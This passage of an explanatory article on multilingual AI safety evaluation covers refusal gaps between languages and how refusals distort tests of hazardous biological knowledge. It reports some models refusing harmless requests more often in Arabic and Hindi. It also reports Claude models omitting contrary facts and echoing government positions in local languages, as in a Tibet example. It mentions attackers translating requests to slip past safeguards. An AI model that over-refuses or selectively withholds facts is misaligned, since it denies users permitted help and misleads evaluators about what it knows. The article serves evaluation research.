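| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The gap in safety scores between English and the African languages was 2 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 5 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 44 for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores reflect more than refusals, because a good reply to a harmless request also raises them. The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have scored Luna too highly. But that would raise Luna's scores in both English and the African languages, so it is unlikely to explain the small gap.

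Oppong and colleagues took internal measurements only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about models such as Luna. The results suggest that literal translation is not the main problem in small models. When native speakers rewrote harmful requests to suit the local culture, the shift along the English refusal direction was about as weak as for literal translations.

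### Refusal rates from a developer

Some leading models now refuse harmful requests at nearly the same rate across the most widely used languages. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results for seven languages. In the table, the unsafe rate is the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmless response, and the last column is the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that Opus 4.6 refused.

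| Language | Unsafe rate, Sonnet 4.5 | Unsafe rate, Opus 4.6 | Harmless requests refused, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.40% | 0.89% | 0.37% |
| Russian | 1.96% | 0.39% | 0.35% |
| Chinese | 2.66% | 0.36% | 0.56% |
| French | 1.54% | 0.28% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 2.91% | 0.28% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 2.08% | 0.22% | 1.06% |
| Arabic | 1.81% | 0.13% | 1.09% |

English was the safest language for the older Sonnet 4.5 and the least safe for Opus 4.6, although every difference is under 2 points. The last two columns show that Opus 4.6 generally refused more harmless requests in languages where it gave fewer unsafe replies. It gave the fewest unsafe replies and refused the most harmless requests in Arabic and Hindi, and did the reverse in English and Russian.

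Opus 4.6 therefore seems to be more cautious in some languages than in English, but not necessarily better at recognising harm in them. Anthropic also suggests that the model's balance of caution differs slightly between languages. The same could be true of Grok, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often it refused clearly harmless requests in each language.

All seven languages have plenty of text online, so these figures don't show how Claude behaves in a language such as Somali. Anthropic also ran its harder tests, which disguise the intent of harmful requests, only in English. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reports only combined results for the seven languages. The model gave harmless responses to 96.65% of harmful requests without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and 99.20% with the one used in the Claude app. This difference,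 about 2.5 points, is larger than any gap between languages in the table.

### Why the answer depends on the model and the language

Part of the apparent conflict between these results comes from large differences in the models' abilities. To refuse properly in a language, a model has to understand the request, recognise the harm, and write a clear reply. Leading models can do this in major languages, and their developers test for safety in several of them. These models are also far from complying with most harmful requests, so a small extra difficulty in one language rarely changes whether they refuse. The remaining differences may reflect how cautious a model is in each language, and the refusal rate can be higher in English or in another language.

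Small open models often have a narrower margin and weaker language skills. Among the ten models Azime and colleagues scored, those that wrote African languages better generally had a smaller safety gap. The main exception was GPT-OSS 20B, which wrote those languages very poorly but had a gap of only 20 points, partly because its English safety score was the lowest of the ten.

Training a model on African languages seems to make it safer in those languages but less safe in English. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, a Qwen model adapted to African languages, scored 15 points higher on safety in those languages than the ordinary Qwen3.5 4B and 8 points lower in English. The English drop is consistent with a finding in the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* that training a model on a new language can weaken its safety training, even when the new text is harmless.

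A model that recognises unsafe requests doesn't always reply to them safely. A larger version, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, was the best open model at labelling requests as safe or unsafe, averaging 90.6%, but it scored only 55.1 for the safety of its own replies in African languages. Aziz and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which a model detects harm but doesn't act on it. Poor writing could also explain the low safety score, since the model scored only 46.3 for language quality.

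A small model may perform so badly in the least-resourced languages that its refusal rate is little evidence of its safety. A model that can't write a useful paragraph in Somali is unlikely to give much harmful help in it. The risk may be greater with more capable models whose safety training hasn't kept up with their language skills, as was probably true of GPT-4 in 2023. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these studies varies language ability and safety training separately.

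### Facts left out in one language

A model can also hold back ordinary facts in one language that it gives in another. Anthropic noticed this in earlier Claude models with questions about politics in countries that restrict political speech. Answers to questions asked in the local language followed the government's position more closely than the English answers did and left out more of the information that contradicts it, though they contained no outright falsehoods.

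To measure the effect, Anthropic asked its models politically controversial questions about four countries, in English and in a local language. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each answer from 1 (opposed to the government's position) to 10 (full agreement). Answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the governments' positions significantly more in the local languages than in English. The difference was much smaller in Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic attributes to training meant to make answers consistent across languages. It was slightly larger in Opus 4.6 than in Opus 4.5.

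When asked in Chinese whether Tibet is part of China, Sonnet 4.5 said that it is, called it one of five autonomous regions, and offered to talk about its history, culture or tourism, without mentioning any dispute. Asked the same question, Opus 4.5 gave both China's position and that of the Tibetan government-in-exile, including the view that China occupied Tibet by force in 1950.

Sonnet 4.5 answered the question, so it did not technically refuse. But an evaluator who relied on its Chinese answer could conclude that it didn't know about the dispute, much as a refusal can hide what a model knows. A model of this size had very likely learned about the dispute.

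The evidence that models withhold such facts is reasonably good, though indirect. The ratings measure agreement with a government rather than the number of facts left out, and one of the compared models did the grading. But Anthropic also compared answers by hand and found that the ratings captured the general trend. The models may also have learned the official account from text in the local language rather than from safety training. Asking directly about a missing fact in both languages would show whether the model can recall it in the local language.

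## What can a knowledge test run only in English show?

A model may score low on an English test because it refused questions it could have answered, or because it can recall some of the facts only in another language. Testing in a second language can reveal both kinds of hidden knowledge. But an evaluator can also get the refused answers in English by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

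### Attempts and accuracy

If refusals count as failures, a test score is the product of two shares:

score = share of questions attempted × share of attempts that are correct

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 hard-to-guess questions about a dangerous subject. In English, the model attempts 70, refuses 30 and gets 86% of its attempts right, so its score is 0.70 × 0.86 = 0.60. In Hindi, it attempts 90, refuses 10 and gets 56% of its attempts right, so its score is 0.90 × 0.56 = 0.50. The scores are only 10 points apart because the model attempts more questions in Hindi, which makes up for much of its lower accuracy on the questions it attempts.

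Suppose that 20 of the 50 correct Hindi answers are to questions the model refused in English. The model has then correctly answered at least 80 questions across the two languages, 60 in English and another 20 in Hindi. The total could be as high as 90 if it also got right in Hindi the ten questions it got wrong in English. The Hindi test reveals much knowledge that the English test missed, even though the Hindi score is lower.

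The evaluator then repeats the test with a helpful-only version of the model, which attempts every question. Suppose it correctly answers 24 of the 30 questions previously refused in English and 4 of the 10 previously refused in Hindi, and its other answers don't change.

| Version | Language | Attempted | Correct | Accuracy on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | English | 70 | 60 | 86% |
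| Released | Hindi | 90 | 50 | 56% |
| Helpful-only | English | 100 | 84 | 84% |
| Helpful-only | Hindi | 100 | 54 | 54% |

The difference between the languages grows from 10 to 30 points, all of it now due to a gap in knowledge. Testing in Hindi can also add less, because the model misses only 16 questions in English. If it answers 4 of those correctly in Hindi, the total answered correctly in at least one language is 88. Testing the helpful-only version in English already reveals most of the knowledge that Hindi revealed in the released model, and only those 4 answers require a second language.

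### Scoring the questions a model refuses

Without a helpful-only version, an evaluator has to make an assumption about the refused questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, leaves them out and reports accuracy on the rest. In the invented example, this gives 86% in English, close to the 84% that the helpful-only version scored. But the estimate could be far off if a model refuses the questions it is least likely, or most likely, to answer correctly.

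A test score is least informative when the model refuses nearly every question. In April 2026, SecureBio gave a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work on pathogens of particular concern. The model refused 0.1% of the questions and scored 64.7%. Two older models scored higher on the questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the test and Claude Opus 4 more than 90%. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the few questions it answered is therefore weak evidence of how it would have done on the rest.

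Another option is to count every refusal as correct, which gives an upper limit on the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores with and without this adjustment for four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. The thresholds in the table are based on the performance of human experts.

| Test | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
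| Virology Capabilities Test | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (published lab procedures) | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

How refusals are scored changes the result only on the tacit knowledge test, which has 60 questions with four options each. The two percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and 6 wrong answers. To reach the passing threshold of 48, the model would need to get 10 of the 16 right. Random guessing would get it about 4, for a total score of 70%. If it were as accurate on the 16 as on the questions it answered, it would get about 14 right and score 86%. It probably knows enough to pass, but the released model's answers alone aren't enough to confirm this.

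It can also be hard to tell whether a model has refused. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the solution. On one task from a series on protein design, every run contained a refusal, yet the average score was above zero. An evaluator who discards all replies that contain a refusal would miss the knowledge in these partial solutions.

### What developers report

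OpenAI and Anthropic already use helpful-only models in some of these tests. OpenAI adjusted for refusals in the four tests in the table, but it also ran a helpful-only version on most of its tests for more severe risks, such as help with designing new biological threats. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports several scores from an earlier helpful-only version because refusals had lowered the results. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks.

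Removing safeguards can also make a model slightly worse. GPT-6 Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 on a protein prediction task, against 0.40 for the ordinary version, but did slightly better on another task (0.45 against 0.42). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier OpenAI model that did better with safeguards than without on two tests. It therefore makes sense to test both versions and report the higher score, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026.

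The sections on chemical and biological tests in these three system cards don't state the language of the questions, which was presumably English. Anthropic did test how Sonnet 5 handles harmful requests in seven named languages, but those tests don't show whether the model knows more about a dangerous subject in one of those languages than in another.

Current reporting standards don't necessarily require evaluators to state the language of their questions. STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, including which safeguards were active, how many times the evaluator ran the test, and whether the evaluator set the thresholds beforehand, but its summary checklist has no item about language.

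There appears to be no public test of hazardous chemical or biological knowledge in several languages. The closest large exercises do not measure such knowledge. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, announced one such exercise, which Vij and colleagues later wrote up. It tested whether models responded safely, not how much they knew. Developers may have run multilingual knowledge tests privately, since they increasingly keep tests of this kind secret.

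### Knowledge recorded in other languages

The main argument for testing in other languages appears in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Some relevant technical knowledge exists mainly in non-English literature and communities, so a test in English may understate what a model can provide. The Forum presents this as a possibility and gives no figures or examples.

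The argument holds only if a model has learned hazardous facts from text in another language and recalls them less well in English. Models clearly have this difficulty with ordinary facts, but technical facts may transfer more easily. Chemical formulas and the Latin names of species look the same in many languages, which makes them easier to recognise than names written in different scripts.

It is harder to find out whether models have learned such facts at all. Developers don't publish their training text, and they may filter out some dangerous material before training. SecureBio, for example, has written 542 prompts partly to help developers decide which biological information to leave out. A filter that works better in English than in other languages could leave a model with hazardous knowledge that comes mostly from non-English text, which an English test would be especially likely to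 miss.

Translating an existing English test would not reveal what a model knows about facts recorded only in other languages. If all the questions come from English sources, translating them will usually lower the score, because the model is no longer questioned in the facts' source language. A fact recorded only in Russian would still be missing from the test. To test for it, someone has to write a question based on the Russian source.

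### How much the missing knowledge matters

Most recent research in biology and chemistry is in English, and scientists who work in other languages often publish in English too. A model has therefore had many chances to learn the important facts in English.

Much of what current tests measure may not come from published text. OpenAI expects hands-on laboratory skill to be one of the main obstacles for a novice. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out procedures they had used themselves and changed several steps in any procedure taken from a publication. A model can't recall the answers from a paper in any language, so it has to reason from what it knows about similar work. A change of language tends to impair reasoning less than recall of isolated facts.

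For some models, a higher score in another language would make no practical difference. Mythos 5.1, for example, scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where human experts averaged 22.1%. Anthropic already protects it with the safeguards meant for models that might help people produce known biological weapons.

An understated score matters more when a model is just below a threshold. On ProtocolQA, GPT-6 Astra was almost 9 points below the threshold even with refusals counted as correct. Diskind and colleagues found that working in other languages added only about 4 points on ECLeKTic's English questions. That gain would not close the gap, though the gain may be different on questions about laboratory procedures. Accuracy near a threshold is especially important for open models, because a developer usually can't take back the weights after release.

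Search makes what a model has memorised less important. The experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic could use web search and research tools. A model that can find and read a Russian paper doesn't need to have memorised its contents.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that evaluators should measure uplift, meaning how much more someone can do with a model than without it. It recommends working out what people can find by searching the web in each language. A Russian speaker who could find a fact in five minutes gains little from a model that has memorised it. Memorised knowledge matters more when the source is hard to find, or when someone runs an open model offline.

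These replies make it less likely, but not impossible, that English-only tests miss something important. McCaslin and colleagues distinguish results that "rule in" a capability from results that "rule out" one. If a model passes the threshold in English, it has the capability the test measures, whatever its scores in other languages. If it fails in English, an evaluator who wants to rule out the capability still needs a reason to think the model wouldn't do much better in another language. A score far below the threshold on an easy test may be reason enough, since a language gap would have to be very large to change the result.

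### Thirteen guesses at a four-option question

Testing in more languages can also make a model seem to know more than it does. Suppose an evaluator counts a question as known if the model gets it right in at least one language. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time. The chance that at least one of *n* independent guesses is right is

1 − 0.75ⁿ

The table shows what would happen if a model with no knowledge at all took a test of 60 questions.

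| Number of languages | Chance of at least one correct guess | Expected number counted as known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 15 |
| 3 | 57.8% | 35 |
| 6 | 82.2% | 49 |
| 13 | 97.6% | 59 |

With six languages, this model would on average pass OpenAI's 80% threshold for its 60 questions on tacit knowledge, and with 13 it would seem able to answer almost every question.

The format of the test affects the size of the problem. Each question on the Virology Capabilities Test has between four and ten statements, and the model must select exactly the true ones. With four statements there are 16 possible selections, so 13 random guesses would include the right one 57% of the time. With ten statements there are 1,024, and the figure falls to about 1%. But a model that can judge most of the statements correctly has far fewer selections to choose from, so its chances are much better.

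The same doubt applies to the Hindi answers in the first example if the questions have four options. Of the 30 questions that the model refused in English, it answered 20 correctly in Hindi. If it could recall 17 of the answers and guessed the other 13, it would get about 3 of those 13 right by luck. Only about 17 of the 20 correct answers would then reflect factual knowledge.

One control is to ask the question the same number of times in English. If 13 attempts in English find as many correct answers as one attempt in each of 13 languages, using more languages has added nothing. This is much fairer than comparing 13 languages with a single English attempt, but it can still overstate the benefit of using many languages. A model that doesn't know the answer may repeat the same guess in English but guess afresh in each language. In the extreme case, if the model knows nothing and the question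 has four options, 13 attempts in English would find the right answer 25% of the time, while one attempt in each of 13 languages would find it 97.6% of the time.

The evaluator can avoid this by counting one final answer per question, such as the most common of the 13. If the guesses are random and ties are broken at random, each option is equally likely to be chosen, so a model that knows none of the answers scores 25% however many languages it uses. However, this rule will miss a fact that the model recalls in only one or two languages. Another rule could give more weight to the answer in the fact's likely source language, as long as it doesn't use the answer key.

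The evaluator also has to choose the rule for combining languages before seeing the results. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time in each of 13 languages, with independent errors. On a 60-question test, its score in its best language would be about 70% by luck alone. Reporting that score as the model's true ability would overstate it by 10 points. McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to state whether they set their thresholds before or after running a test. Developers could also state when they chose the languages and the rule for combining them.

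### A test that could separate the causes

A useful test would include questions from sources in several languages, each asked in both English and its source language. The table shows invented results for a helpful-only model with English and Korean sources.

| Source of the questions | Asked in English | Asked in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 62% |
| Korean | 45% | 55% |

An English-only test built in the usual way would produce only the 70% score. It would miss that the model scores 10 points higher in Korean than in English on questions from Korean sources. Translating the test into Korean wouldn't reveal this either, because the score would fall to 62% and testing in Korean would seem to add little. That drop also shows that the model isn't simply better at answering in Korean, so the 10 points are a reasonable estimate of how much an English test would understate what the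 model knows about the topics in the Korean-source questions.

The 45% also shows that the model can give many facts from Korean sources when asked in English. Writing new questions from Korean sources and asking them in English might find more hidden knowledge than translating the old questions into Korean. The people writing the questions would need to read Korean, but the graders would not.

Translation errors could produce the same 10-point difference. If a translator gets a technical term wrong in the English version, the model may fail for a reason unrelated to its knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this work requires subject expertise as well as fluency. Giving the model the source text along with each question, as Goldman and colleagues did, would help expose such errors.

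A model can answer the same question differently each time, so each version of a question needs several attempts. The evaluator could collect ten answers in English and ten in Korean, then compare the final answer selected from those 20 with one selected from 20 English attempts. The same rule should select both final answers. Testing both the released model and the helpful-only version would show how much refusals contribute to the results in each language.

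The test also needs enough questions. Suppose the model gets 30% of the questions right in only one of the two languages, and scores 9 points higher overall in Korean. With 60 questions, the standard error of that difference would be about 7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 322 questions, as in the Virology Capabilities Test, the standard error would be about 3 points, and we could be fairly confident that the difference is real. Many tests of hazardous knowledge have too few questions to detect a language gap of the size that seems likely.

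Multiple-choice questions avoid most problems with grading, but free-text answers need a judge that works equally well in every language. A judge can do badly in one language and still have a high average. If it agrees with experts on 95% of answers in nine languages and on 75% in a tenth, its overall agreement is still 93%. The Forum recommends checking model judges separately in each language before relying on them.

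It also recommends reporting results by language, type of harm and elicitation method instead of as a single score. For a knowledge test, the most useful figures would be the numbers of correct, wrong and refused answers in each language, and the number of questions the model got right in another language but not in English. A reader could then calculate the attempt rate, the accuracy and the possible effect of guessing.

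### Which languages, and how many?

More than 7,000 languages exist, but most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20. The Forum suggests dividing languages into tiers. High-priority languages would get full tests, and developers would choose them based on number of speakers, the presence of people who might pose a threat, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources. A larger group would get basic tests. For low-resource languages, the aim would be a minimum level of safety and more research. The Forum doesn't say which languages belong in each tier or how many there should be.

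Tests of knowledge and tests of refusal probably need different sets of languages. The Forum recommends testing refusals in more languages, because an attacker can translate a request into any language where the safeguards are weak. The best candidates for knowledge tests are languages with a large technical literature, such as Chinese, Russian, Japanese and German.

A knowledge test may need only a few well-chosen languages, since Diskind and colleagues found that three languages per question worked about as well as the full set. Languages in different scripts should be especially informative. An evaluator could start with English and three or four others, and keep adding languages only while each new one produces correct answers that extra attempts in English do not.

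### Cost and secrecy

The main expense would probably be checking the translations rather than computing time. With 300 questions, five languages, ten attempts and two versions of a model, the test would need 30,000 answers, plus the additional English attempts for comparison. Translating the questions into four languages would produce 1,200 translations, and if two experts each spent 15 minutes on every translation, the checks would take 600 hours. Few people have both the language skills and the expertise in chemistry or biology, and even fewer also have permission to see sensitive questions.

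Each additional language also increases the risk of a leak. The questions may contain dangerous information, and translators, translation software and grading platforms would all have access to it. Export controls can restrict who may see the material in other countries. If the questions or their translations end up in training data, later models may score well because they were trained on the test. The Forum therefore recommends keeping such tests private and replacing the questions regularly.

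Secrecy makes the results harder to check, but developers could still publish the method and the totals. STREAM lets developers omit sensitive details if they share them with an independent party that confirms this in the report. The Forum suggests that national AI safety institutes could bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities. The institutes have some experience of this from translating prompts for their joint exercise.

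Researchers could also begin with harmless questions. SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and a multilingual test of similar material could measure how well technical knowledge crosses between languages without describing anything especially dangerous. Evaluators would still have to account for refusals, because Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of SecureBio's test. The results would show whether the language gap is as large for laboratory knowledge as it is for voice actors and local festivals, which researchers can now only guess, though they wouldn't show how much a model knows about weapons.
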